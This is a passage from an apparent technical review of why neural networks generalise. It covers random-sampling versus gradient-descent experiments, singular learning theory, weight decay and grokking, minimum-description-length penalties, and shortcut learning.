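The two methods mostly found the same functions. In both cases, a few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability. The probabilities that the two methods gave these functions typically agreed to within a factor of ten, although the average function has a probability of about $10^{-30}$. The functions that both methods found accounted for 97.70% of the gradient-descent runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian-process samples. The average test error was 1.88% for gradient descent and 1.61% for the samples, so gradient descent did not generalise better than sampling on this task.

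Mingard and colleagues also found strong correlations between random sampling and training when they used other optimisers, convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, and an LSTM on film reviews. Most of these comparisons needed a further approximation to the posterior, and the agreement was looser. The neural tangent kernel, which approximates gradient descent with infinite width and infinitely small steps, predicted trained networks less well than the Gaussian process, which models random sampling. Ten million samples from the neural tangent kernel missed functions that accounted for about a third of the real gradient-descent runs.

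The main weakness is that nobody sampled the weights of an actual network. The Gaussian process is exact only at infinite width, so its agreement with trained networks might not carry over to Guess and Check on networks of ordinary size.

### Guess and Check on small training sets

Chiang and colleagues sampled actual networks. They first showed that bad solutions exist by training small networks to fit 11 examples while deliberately failing on five test examples. Ordinary training on the 11 examples does not find such solutions. They then replaced gradient descent with several optimisers that use no gradients, including Guess and Check, and reported test accuracy comparable to gradient descent's. They concluded that good generalisation does not depend strongly on the choice of optimiser.

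These experiments needed very small training sets. Random guessing fits 32 binary labels about once in 4.3 billion attempts. Random networks do better on real data, but the number of attempts needed still grows exponentially with the number of examples.

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the comparison and found a fault in the initialisation. Chiang and colleagues had drawn every starting weight uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights of this size produce large outputs, so once a network classifies its training examples correctly, its loss is tiny and the gradients almost vanish. Training then effectively stops while the boundary between the classes is still close to some examples. Guess and Check is unaffected, because rescaling a layer in these networks changes the size of the outputs but not the classification.

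Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 small convolutional networks to tell 0s from 7s using 16 images. With the original starting weights, gradient descent reached an average test accuracy of 83.6%, compared with 82.8% for Guess and Check. With a standard, smaller initialisation, gradient descent reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of Guess and Check hardly changed. They also ran gradient descent on networks that Guess and Check had found, and it improved almost all of them even though they already fitted all 16 images.

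This is good evidence that the optimiser matters, at least in this regime. Part of gradient descent's advantage is that it continues after the network classifies every training example correctly, and moves the boundary further from the examples. This does not seem to explain the whole advantage, because after a single pass through the data, gradient-trained networks had margins similar to those of sampled networks but were more accurate than sampled networks with the same normalised loss.

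Wider networks did better under gradient descent but not under Guess and Check, so Peleg and Hein attributed the benefit of width to the optimiser. Adding layers worsened results under Guess and Check, and either worsened or did not improve them under gradient descent. They attributed this effect to the architecture. But they used at most 32 training images from MNIST and 24 from CIFAR-10, and they did not claim that depth is harmful when data are plentiful.

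### Counting networks with the Wang-Landau algorithm

Physicists have methods for estimating volumes far too small to find by random sampling. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) applied one of them to a small network that classified points on a spiral. Among the weight settings with zero training error, those that filled the most volume had very high test accuracy, and this accuracy rose with the network's depth.

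Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on larger training sets, using methods borrowed from molecular dynamics. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026), the typical low-loss network in many of Yang and colleagues' models generalised as well as or better than a carefully optimised one. In one example, the advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough. Pakman and colleagues suspected that this result differed from Peleg and Hein's because of the amount of data, so they measured volumes at training set sizes in between.

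Their networks have binary weights, each either −1 or +1, so volume is a matter of counting. Let $g(A,Q)$ be the number of weight settings with training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$. For a network with $N$ weights,

$$\sum_{A,Q} g(A,Q) = 2^N$$

The smallest network had 75,958 weights, so the total has 22,866 digits and no one can count the settings directly. The Wang-Landau algorithm estimates $g$ with a random walk. It begins with the same estimate for every pair $(A,Q)$ and a factor $r = e$, then repeats these steps:

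1. Flip a few weights, usually three to nine, and compute the new accuracies $(A',Q')$.
2. Accept the change with probability $\min\left(1,\ g(A,Q)/g(A',Q')\right)$, using the current estimates. Otherwise keep the old weights.
3. Multiply the estimate of $g$ at the walk's current accuracies by $r$, and add one to the count of visits there.
4. Once the visits are spread almost evenly, reset the counts and replace $r$ with $\sqrt{r}$.

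The second step makes the walk less likely to enter states that are common according to the current estimates. If the estimate for some pair is too low, the walk visits that pair too often, and each visit raises the estimate. When the estimates have the right proportions, the walk visits all pairs equally often. The corrections shrink along with $r$, and Pakman and colleagues stopped when $\ln r$ reached $2^{-17}$.

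To make this feasible, they considered only networks with at most five training errors and with test accuracy in a ten-point range around the peak of the density. They ran several walks that covered overlapping ranges and could exchange networks with each other. The longest run still took 645 hours.

The experiments used ten-class problems from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with 30, 300 or 600 training images. They tested the base network, a deeper one with an extra convolutional layer, and a wider one with about twice as many weights. Each cell below gives test accuracy in per cent for random sampling, gradient descent on the full training set, and stochastic gradient descent on small batches, in that order. The sampling figure is the accuracy at which $g$ peaks for zero training error. The density falls so steeply on both sides of the peak that Guess and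 Check would almost certainly find a network with close to that accuracy.

| Data and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
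| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

Gradient descent outperforms random sampling in every comparison, but its lead generally shrinks as the training set grows. Across the twelve comparisons at each size, the lead averages 25 points with 30 images, 12 with 300 and just under 10 with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the dominant bias shifts from the optimiser's to the architecture's as data accumulate.

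The architecture's contribution is clear from the sampled networks alone. Guessing the unseen labels at random would give 10% accuracy. On MNIST with 600 images, the base network reaches 75% without an optimiser, and gradient descent adds another 13.5 points. With 30 images, random sampling gains 18.5 points over guessing, and gradient descent adds another 30.

The trend is less secure than it appears from the averages. All twelve gaps narrow between 30 and 300 images, but four widen again between 300 and 600. Many of these later changes are small compared with the variation between training runs, which has a standard deviation of up to eight points. The trend also depends on the measure used. With 30 MNIST images, the sampled base network makes 1.7 times as many test errors as the one trained by full gradient descent, and with 600 images it makes 2.2 times as many. The gap in points shrinks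 partly because both methods make fewer errors with more images. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio does fall for all three networks.

The experiment also can't show the effect of a preference for small weights, one of the main candidates for an optimiser's bias, because every setting of $N$ binary weights of size 1 has the same sum of squares. And 600 images is still a tiny training set. The results fit a smooth transition from Peleg and Hein's findings to those of Yang and colleagues, but sampling never matches gradient descent within the range that Pakman and colleagues measured. The agreement that Mingard and colleagues found with 10,000 images also suggests such a transition, though they used a different kind of network and a different approximation.

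### What theory says about width and depth

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proved that the question in its title has no single answer, even in a very simple model. The task is to recover a low-rank matrix (one with few independent rows) from a limited number of measurements. The learner represents its guess as a product of several weight matrices, optionally with an activation function between them. Many products match the measurements, and the low-rank ones generalise.

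One theorem shows that as the matrices get wider, Guess and Check gets worse, until fitting the measurements helps no more than ignoring them. It applies to networks with no activation or with one satisfying $\sigma(-z) = -\sigma(z)$, such as tanh. A second theorem shows that Guess and Check becomes perfect as the number of matrices grows, provided there is no activation and the weights are normally distributed and rescaled so that their product keeps a fixed size. Roughly, a very wide product behaves like a matrix of independent random entries, so the measured part carries no information about the rest. A long product of random matrices, however, is close to rank one. In Alexander and colleagues' experiments, gradient descent generalised well throughout.

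The optimiser is provably necessary in the wide case, but the model is too simple to conclude from it that wide networks in general need gradient descent. Pakman and colleagues found that sampled wide networks did better than the base network in five of six comparisons.

For ReLU networks there is a more encouraging result. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, analysed Guess and Check with continuous weights drawn uniformly from a bounded range, on a network of width $W$ and depth $D$. If a smaller network of width $w$ and depth $d$ can explain the data, then with high probability the error on new inputs is at most of order

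$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $n$ is the number of training examples. The large network has about $W^2D$ weights, so the bound can be far smaller than a count of the weights would suggest. With $W = 1{,}000$, $D = 10$, $w = 10$ and $d = 2$, the numerator is 200,000, while the network has about ten million weights.

The proof compares the volumes of weight space occupied by bad and good solutions. A function with error $t$ fits $n$ random examples with probability at most $e^{-tn}$, so bad solutions become exponentially rare as $n$ grows. Good solutions are plentiful because one small network fits inside the large one in a huge number of ways. The small network's weights are copied into $w$ units of each layer, and the other units have offsets so negative that their ReLU outputs are always zero. The weights leading out of those other units can then take any value.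 In the example above, about 99% of the weights in each layer are free. The copied weights can also vary slightly, provided that small changes to them do not alter the function much.

Madhow and Wang extended the result to training sets with some corrupted labels, but they acknowledge that nobody trains networks by randomly sampling weights. Their theorem is compatible with the negative result for wide matrix products because the bound grows in proportion to $W$, so on a fixed training set it becomes useless as the network widens, and because a network without offsets and ReLUs cannot silence units by this construction. The theorem also assumes that a small network explains the data. It provides a mechanism for a global simplicity bias, with complexity measured by the size of the smallest adequate network, but does not establish which real tasks are simple in that sense.

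### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes volume more finely. Take a point $\theta^*$ where the loss $L$ has a local minimum, and let $V(c)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $c$ of that minimum. As $c$ shrinks towards zero, the volume shrinks as a power of $c$:

$$V(c) \sim c^{\lambda}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. If the loss rises quadratically in every direction, $\lambda$ is half the number of weights. If the network can change some weights without changing its loss, $\lambda$ is smaller, so it reflects how many weights matter near that point. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* concludes that "overparametrized" models are not really overparametrized.

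A Bayesian learner with $n$ examples weights each setting by $e^{-nL(\theta)}$. Settings with a loss within about $1/n$ of the minimum keep most of their weight, and the learner effectively discards the rest. The total weight of the region is then about $e^{-nL}V(1/n)$, or $e^{-nL}n^{-\lambda}$, where $L$ now stands for the loss at the minimum. Its negative logarithm is the free energy:

$$F \approx nL + \lambda \ln n$$

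The learner gives higher posterior probability to regions with lower free energy. Suppose two regions have equal loss, one with $\lambda = 10$ and the other with $\lambda = 30$, and $n = 1{,}000$. Their free energies differ by $20 \ln 1{,}000$, or about 138 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), so the region with $\lambda = 10$ is favoured by a factor of $e^{138}$, about $10^{60}$. The other region could make up the difference if its loss were 0.138 lower per example. With 100,000 examples, a loss only 0.0023 lower per example would be enough, so a Bayesian learner moves to more complex solutions as data accumulate.

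The formula is an approximation for large $n$ and leaves out constant factors in the volume, which can be enormous for real networks. Scherlis and Belrose therefore estimate the volume itself and not just its exponent. They estimated that random weights would reproduce the behaviour of Pythia 31M, a small language model, to within a narrow tolerance with a probability of about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. They also found that networks which had overfitted and generalised badly sat in smaller regions of weight space, as the volume hypothesis predicts.

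Joar Skalse, a co-author of the 2020 study with Mingard, objects that none of this explains generalisation. The learning coefficient describes how weights map to functions near a point, and nothing in its definition makes the favoured functions simple in any independent sense. A learner with a single weight $w$ illustrates the problem:

$$f_w(x) = x^9 + w^3(1 - x^9)$$

At $w = 0$ the learner computes $x^9$, and at $w = 1$ it computes the constant function 1. Every value of $w$ fits the single training example $f(1) = 1$. The factor $w^3$ stays below 0.001 in size for any $w$ within 0.1 of zero, but it is within 0.001 of 1 only when $w$ is within about 0.0003 of 1. The neighbourhood of $x^9$ is therefore about 300 times as large, and its learning coefficient is $1/6$, compared with $1/2$ for the constant function, so the learner is strongly biased toward the more complicated function.

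Skalse accepts that in real networks a low learning coefficient probably corresponds to a simple function. But this is an extra assumption about the architecture, and he argues that once we make it, the bias of the parameter-function map explains generalisation without the rest of the theory. His own explanation also requires gradient descent to behave roughly like random sampling, which Peleg and Hein's results contradict for very small training sets.

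Defenders of the theory reply that the learning coefficient measures how much extra precision is needed to refine a nearly correct setting of the weights in a particular architecture. It therefore depends on the model and can differ from the length of the shortest program. They also suggest that low coefficients and simple functions should go together in neural networks, because a function that a small network can compute leaves many weights free in a larger one. In Madhow and Wang's construction, for example, only the copied weights need greater precision as the tolerance shrinks, so only they add to $\lambda$.

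This reply answers the charge that the coefficient is unrelated to simplicity, at least if simplicity means the size of the smallest adequate network. It does not explain why those functions should be correct on new data. Skalse responds that one must still assume that small networks describe the world well, which amounts to assuming that the network's bias suits its tasks.

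## Weight decay and description length as training penalties

Researchers disagree about the form of the simplicity biases that come from architecture and gradient descent, partly because nobody designed them. A penalty added to the training loss has a known formula, so we can ask more directly whether a fixed ranking of functions by complexity leads training to the right function.

Weight decay is the usual penalty. It charges for weights rather than functions, and many settings of the weights compute the same function, so its price for a function is the cost of the cheapest setting. In a ReLU network this price has a simple form. A ReLU unit passes positive inputs on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying its incoming weight $w$ by a positive number $a$ and dividing its outgoing weight $v$ by $a$ therefore leaves the output the same:

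$$\frac{v}{a}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a w x) = v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w x)$$

The two weights now cost $a^2w^2 + v^2/a^2$, which is smallest when $a^2 = |v/w|$:

$$\min_{a>0}\left(a^2w^2 + \frac{v^2}{a^2}\right) = 2|wv|$$

For example, weights of 8 and 0.5 cost 64.25, while weights of 2 and 2 do the same job for 8.

The minimum is proportional to the unit's strength $|wv|$, not to its square. A unit of strength 0.01 costs 0.02, whereas a penalty on squared strength would charge only 0.0001, so weight decay can shut down units that barely improve the fit. It also gives no reward for spreading the work. Splitting a strength of 1 equally among 100 identical units would cut the sum of squared strengths from 1 to 0.01, but the price under weight decay stays at 2. Weight decay on a ReLU network therefore favours few active units. (With several inputs, $|w|$ becomes the length of the vector of incoming weights.)

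Many of the experiments below use AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each gradient by a running average of its size and shrinks the weights in a separate step. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, worked out what this does once the weights stop changing. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss for the weight $\theta_i$, $\lambda$ the decay strength and $\epsilon$ a small constant in the rescaling step. The two steps cancel when

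$$\frac{g_i}{|g_i|+\epsilon} + \lambda\theta_i = 0, \qquad \text{so} \quad g_i \approx -\epsilon\lambda\,\theta_i \ \text{ when } |g_i| \ll \epsilon$$

An ordinary squared penalty with a coefficient of about $\epsilon\lambda$ gives the same condition. With the common settings $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ and $\lambda = 1$, that coefficient is about $10^{-8}$. A penalty this weak can still favor one of two functions that fit the training set, because the loss is almost zero for both.

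### Grokking in modular addition

Modular addition is the best-known case in which weight decay seems to select a rule over a lookup table. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. It trains on some of the $113^2 = 12{,}769$ possible pairs and is tested on the rest.

On this task, networks often show grokking, a long delay between fitting the training set and generalising. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomly picked run of a one-layer transformer. By step 200 it had learned every training pair. Its test loss began to fall only at step 3,500, and it generalised well by step 6,000.

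Neel Nanda and colleagues had already identified the algorithm that such a network ends up with. It represents each number as an angle, adds by rotating, and scores every possible answer $c$ with a sum of cosines at a few frequencies $k$:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

Every cosine equals 1 at the correct answer. A single frequency does not clearly separate the correct answer from wrong ones. With $k=1$, for example, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998. But a wrong answer is very unlikely to score highly at all the chosen frequencies.

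Varma and colleagues explain the delay as a competition between two circuits, or internal mechanisms, that both fit the training pairs. One memorises the pairs and the other computes the rule. Once every training answer is right, the network can still lower its loss by enlarging its logits (the scores it converts into probabilities), which makes it more confident in those answers. Larger logits need larger weights, which weight decay penalises. When these two effects balance, the stronger circuit should be the one that produces larger logits with the same weight norm, which Varma and colleagues call more efficient. Grokking occurs if the rule circuit is more efficient than the memorising circuit but slower to learn.

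They first tested this explanation in a simulation where gradient descent only adjusted the strengths of two ready-made lookup tables. Generalisation was delayed when the generalising table needed smaller weights for the same output and was slower to learn. When it needed larger weights, test loss never fell, and when both tables learned at the same speed, there was no delay. Because the simulation was built around these conditions, it can hardly confirm that real networks meet them. The more interesting evidence comes from varying the amount of data.

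Each extra training pair adds to what a memorising circuit must store, but a circuit that already computes the rule needs nothing new. There should therefore be a critical dataset size below which memorising needs a smaller weight norm than computing the rule, for logits of a given size. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and selected others whose logits came almost entirely from the cosine rule. For logits of a given size, the memorising networks' weight norm rose with the number of examples, while that of the rule-following networks stayed flat. The random seed also mattered a lot, and the most efficient memorising networks needed a smaller norm than the rule-following ones.

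The account predicts that a network that has learned the rule will lose it if training continues on too few examples. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 pairs and then continued on a subset. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other pairs fell from 100% to nearly zero, while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this ungrokking. The drop came at the same dataset size regardless of the strength of weight decay. They had predicted this too, because the strength of the penalty does not affect which circuit is more efficient.

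There is no single critical size, however. With 800 to 1,000 pairs, some of the previously trained networks ended at about 70% test accuracy. A network that started from random weights reached a similar level with about 2,000 pairs. This resembles the test of claim (c) proposed earlier, in which copies of a network with different histories learn different functions from the same data. But when Varma and colleagues trained from both starting points on the same small sets, the networks that began with the rule always reached the lower training loss. The random starts had failed to find this better solution, so the difference came from the search rather than from a changed ranking of solutions. The previously trained networks had also seen the answers to the test pairs during their earlier training.

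Ungrokking also shows that weight norm and description length can favour different solutions. Listing one answer takes $\log_2 113 \approx 6.8$ bits. The expression `(a+b)%113` has nine characters, or 72 bits, so in a programming language with a remainder operator the rule is shorter than a list of eleven answers. In these transformers, the rule needs a smaller weight norm than memorisation only at several hundred pairs or more.

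Weight decay also does not single out one best rule. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported in 2023 that different networks learn different algorithms for modular addition. Even among networks that use the cosine rule, the initial weights influence which frequencies they use. Varma and colleagues suspect that some frequencies are more efficient than others. One of their runs, with 1,532 training pairs, stayed at about 55% test accuracy for ten million passes through the data. Then its weight norm suddenly dropped and its test accuracy rose to 100%, perhaps because training had found a more efficient circuit.

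### Grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete, because grokking also happens without weight decay. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic without weight decay, and its weight norm rose as it generalised. They used a squared-error loss, which has fixed target outputs, so ever-growing logits can't explain the larger norm.

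Kumar and colleagues attribute the delay to lazy training, in which the network behaves like a linear model whose features are fixed at their random starting values. A lazy network can fit the training set, but on some tasks it generalises only after it enters the rich regime, where it adapts its features to the data. For a quadratic target in $D$ dimensions, a lazy network needs on the order of $D^2$ examples, whereas a network that learns features needs on the order of $D$. With a number of examples between these amounts, the network may fit first and generalise later. Multiplying the network's output by a large constant makes training lazier, and they could lengthen or remove the delay by changing this constant alone. This is strong evidence about what controls the timing but weaker evidence about which solution the network reaches with weight decay on, so the two accounts conflict less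 than they seem to.

*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) also divides training into a fast lazy phase and a slow rich one, and treats weight decay as something that triggers or speeds up the change. It holds that, as far as is known, regression tasks, where the targets are continuous numbers, never show grokking without weight decay. But Kumar and colleagues report grokking without it in a regression task with a quadratic target. The two findings may be compatible if their network had fitted its training data only imperfectly when the delay began. The squared error would then still have had a nonzero gradient that could keep changing the weights, whereas a perfect fit would have made that gradient zero.

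Part of the apparent need for weight decay came from rounding error in the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that once a network fits its training set, gradient descent mostly scales up the logits, which lowers the loss without changing any answers. Eventually the correct logit exceeds the others by so much that the computer rounds its probability to exactly 1. The gradient for the correct answer then vanishes, and learning stalls. When Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential function in the loss with one that grows more slowly, networks that had been stuck at chance grokked on three standard tasks without any regularisation, and their weight norm increased substantially. The researchers also removed the delay before generalisation by deleting the part of each gradient that only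 scales the logits.

Barron and colleagues rewrote the computation of the loss to avoid the rounding. They kept the loss itself the same, since a different loss might have introduced a new bias. They trained networks without weight decay to compute $a^2+b^2$ modulo 97. With the standard code, test accuracy reached 61% and then fell to 23%, while with the corrected code it reached 85%. For networks trained with weight decay to compute $a+b$ modulo 31, the correction raised accuracy from 94% to 100%.

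Grokking therefore requires neither weight decay nor a falling weight norm. Circuit efficiency is still a good explanation of which solution a network learns when weight decay is present, and ungrokking is the main evidence for it. Varma and colleagues speculate that gradient descent has an implicit bias towards the same solution, which would also fit with image classifiers generalising well without weight decay. However, the rising norm in Kumar and colleagues' experiment suggests that any such bias is not simply towards small weights.

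### Exact solutions for formal languages

Formal languages allow a stricter test of a penalty, because training can start from a network that is exactly right to see whether it stays that way. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, using recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and predict the next symbol. They used six languages, each with a grammar that sets the probability of every string. The language $a^nb^n$ contains strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Dyck-1 and Dyck-2 contain strings of properly matched brackets, with one kind of bracket in Dyck-1 and two in Dyck-2. The simpler languages need one or two counters, while Dyck-2 and the language of arithmetic formulas need a stack, a memory that keeps track of nesting.

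For each language, Abudy and colleagues began with a "golden" network whose predictions match the grammar's probabilities. They trained it with an L1 penalty (the sum of the weights' absolute values), an L2 penalty (the sum of their squares, as in basic weight decay), an MDL penalty or no penalty. If training moves from a golden network to a worse one, the cause is the objective, because the architecture can represent the solution and training started from it.

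In the MDL objective, the bits for the data equal the cross-entropy loss on the training strings. The bits for the network cover its units, connections, activation functions and weights, with each weight encoded as a fraction. A weight of 1/10 is therefore simpler than 0.02234 (1117/50,000), even though it is larger.

Gradient descent cannot minimise this bit count, which isn't differentiable, so Abudy and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which mutates a population of networks and keeps those with better scores. Mutations could change the architecture and weights in the first experiment, but only the weights and offsets in the second. Networks without a penalty could grow to at most three times the golden network's description length. The table shows the percentage by which test loss exceeded the theoretical optimum in each experiment.

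| Language | Example | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $a^nb^n$ | aaabbb | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 11.4 / 0.1 | 13.0 / 0.2 |
| $a^nb^nc^n$ | aaabbbccc | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 3.2 / 0.0 | 0.6 / 0.1 |
| Dyck-1 | (((()))(())) | 0.1 / 0.1 | 7.5 / 1.1 | 10.7 / 1.2 | 15.1 / 1.3 |
| Dyck-2 | [()](([()])) | 2.0 / 0.0 | 16.1 / 2.8 | 21.3 / 11.2 | 12.5 / 19.5 |
| Arithmetic | ((1+1)+(1+1)) | −0.4 / 0.1 | 1.0 / 0.4 | 1.4 / 5.1 | 7.0 / 21.3 |
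| Toy English | dogs think that dogs sleep | 2.0 / 0.8 | 12.6 / 12.7 | 21.0 / 39.3 | 39.4 / 38.4 |

No other method came closer to the optimum than MDL on any language. The advantage is clear on the three harder languages, but on the first two, L2 did equally well when only the weights could change. (The small negative value arises because the test set is finite.)

MDL did not always keep the exact solution either. On Dyck-2, the architecture search shortened the network from 579 bits to 327, while the encoded length of the training strings rose by about 9 bits. The total description length fell, but the shorter network is a worse model of the language. If the increase in encoded length grew in proportion to the data, it would take about 29 times as many strings for the original network to have the shorter total. On toy English, the search halved the network's description length, and the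 shorter network gave zero probability to some correct continuations in the test set.

A third experiment used gradient descent on the three languages whose golden networks could be trained this way. The final test loss was at most 1.0% above the optimum without a penalty, but up to 5.0% above it with L1 and up to 4.4% with L2. Abudy and colleagues used only one penalty strength here, and a weaker penalty might have raised the loss less. They claim that MDL selects exact solutions whatever the optimiser, but this experiment could not include MDL, so the claim is untested for gradient descent.

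The choice of description language also helped MDL. The researchers let the search on Dyck-2 use a ready-made unit that takes remainders modulo 3, because the golden network contains one. The encoding counts the bits needed to select this unit but not those needed to build the operation from simpler parts. The exact solution is therefore short partly because the researchers chose a vocabulary that suited the task. This gives some support to the task-relative view, even though the experiment was designed to show the merits of a general penalty.

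### When small weights and short descriptions agree

L2 kept the weights small in these experiments, as intended. *Minimum Description Length for Regularization and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, 2025) reports both the squared norm and the description length of every selected network. For $a^nb^n$, the architecture search with L2 reduced the squared norm from 15 to 2.92, but the description grew from 139 bits to 600. For toy English, the network selected by L2 had a squared norm of 8.23 and needed 1,330 bits, while the one selected by MDL had a squared norm of 33.5 and needed 414 bits.

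The two measures diverge because the norm ignores precision. Suppose a weight lies between $-B$ and $B$, and the network needs its value to the nearest $\delta$. Storing it takes about

$$\log_2\frac{2B}{\delta} \ \text{bits}$$

Halving the range saves one bit, while six more decimal digits of precision add about 20 bits. Abudy gives the extreme example of a network that stores all of *War and Peace* in the digits of a single small weight.

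Exact solutions can also require large weights. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) compares an exact LSTM for $a^nb^n$ with the best trained one, which has a test accuracy of about 77%. The two networks have almost the same training loss before any penalty. With an L2 penalty of strength 0.1, the exact network's loss is about 37,200 and the trained network's is 42, so minimising the penalised loss favours the trained network over the exact one. Under minimum description length (MDL), the order reverses, with 3,920 for the exact network and 5,880 for the trained one. The exact LSTM probably needs large weights because its S-shaped gates are fully open or closed only for extreme inputs.

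If weights have no spare precision, the disagreement can disappear. In the discrete networks from Mingard's thesis, each first-layer weight is −1, 0 or 1. A row of weights encodes one clause of a logical formula: 1 means that an input bit must be 1, −1 means that it must be 0, and 0 means that the clause ignores it. Every non-zero weight has a square of 1, so the squared norm of the first layer $W^{(1)}$ counts the conditions in the formula. Minimising over all the networks that compute $f$ gives the length of its shortest "or of ands" formula, $K_{\mathrm{DNF}}(f)$:

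$$K_{\mathrm{DNF}}(f) = \min_{W^{(1)}\,:\,f_W = f}\ \|W^{(1)}\|^2$$

Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ then approximately multiplies the posterior probability of each function by a factor that falls with formula length:

$$P_\lambda(f \mid S) \propto e^{-\lambda K_{\mathrm{DNF}}(f)}\, P_0(f \mid S)$$

$P_0$ is the posterior without weight decay. The approximation assumes that the smallest network for each function dominates the sum over all networks that compute it.

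Mingard tested this by sampling networks that fit subsets of the 128 seven-bit patterns. On the parity of four bits, weight decay led the network to the exact minimal formula, with eight clauses. Without it, the network found only a fairly simple approximation. Some evidence suggests that regularisation can also shorten descriptions in less artificial networks. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues measured complexity with lossy compression. Complexity rose during memorisation with or without regularisation, but it fell again only in the regularised network, as that network generalised.

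Even in Mingard's networks, a small norm means a short formula rather than a short program. Parity again shows the difference, because a short program can compute it but its shortest formula has $k2^{k-1}$ conditions for $k$ bits, which is 32 for four bits and 448 for seven. Weight decay improved accuracy on parities of up to four bits but could not make up for the formula's length on longer ones. On seven-bit parity, more training data lowered test accuracy.

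## Simple shortcuts and reliable features in image classification

The network failed to learn long parities because the right function was too complex for its simplicity bias. A simplicity bias can also fail when the right function is easy enough to learn, if an even simpler function fits the training data almost as well. In the training set of Waterbirds, a set of photographs for testing image classifiers, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land. A network can get most of the labels right from the background alone, and will then misclassify a duck on a lawn. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls such failures shortcut learning and argues that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of it.

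Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built a data set that shows how strong the effect can be. Each image had a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class always paired a 0 with an automobile, and the other always paired a 1 with a truck. They trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these images, and all four reached 100% accuracy. Then they replaced one half of each image with the same half of a randomly chosen image, so that it no longer predicted the label. The networks' accuracy and confidence stayed the same when the photographs were randomised, but accuracy fell to chance when the digits were.

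The digit was both an easier and a better clue to the label than the photograph, which helps explain why the networks relied on it. GoogLeNet, one of the four networks, got 95.4% of the labels right when given only the photographs, whereas the digit determined the label exactly. Even an ideal classifier could therefore ignore the photograph. Relying on the digit does harm when the correct label depends on the photograph. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) describes a ResNet-18 trained on similar images labeled according to the photograph. Its predictions matched the digit on about 99% of the test images.

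Shah and colleagues also made the simple feature the less accurate one, which is a better test. Their points had 50 coordinates. On one coordinate, a single threshold separated the classes for 90% of the points, but the other 10% lay in a narrow band where the coordinate carried no information. The best possible accuracy from this coordinate was therefore 95%. Each of the other 49 coordinates determined the label perfectly, but the two classes alternated along it in seven slabs, so a classifier needed six linear pieces to separate them. (The number of linear pieces is the measure of complexity here.)

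Fully connected networks learned the slabs perfectly when given only those 49 coordinates, but ignored the slabs when the noisy coordinate was also present. Test accuracy was about 95% and fell to 50% when the researchers randomised the noisy coordinate. Training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so the networks must have memorised many of the ambiguous training points instead of using a rule that would have classified all of them correctly. A search over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay did not help. The bias lowered the networks' accuracy even on ordinary test data, which supports claim (b), that a fixed ranking helps only on tasks that match it.

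### Predictivity and availability

Shah's networks preferred a feature that predicted the label less well, so something other than prediction must have favoured it. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call this availability, meaning how easily a network can extract a feature from the input. A feature's predictivity is how often it gives the right label. They varied the two separately by generating each input $x$ from two hidden numbers, a shortcut $z_s$ and a core feature $z_c$:

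$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c$$

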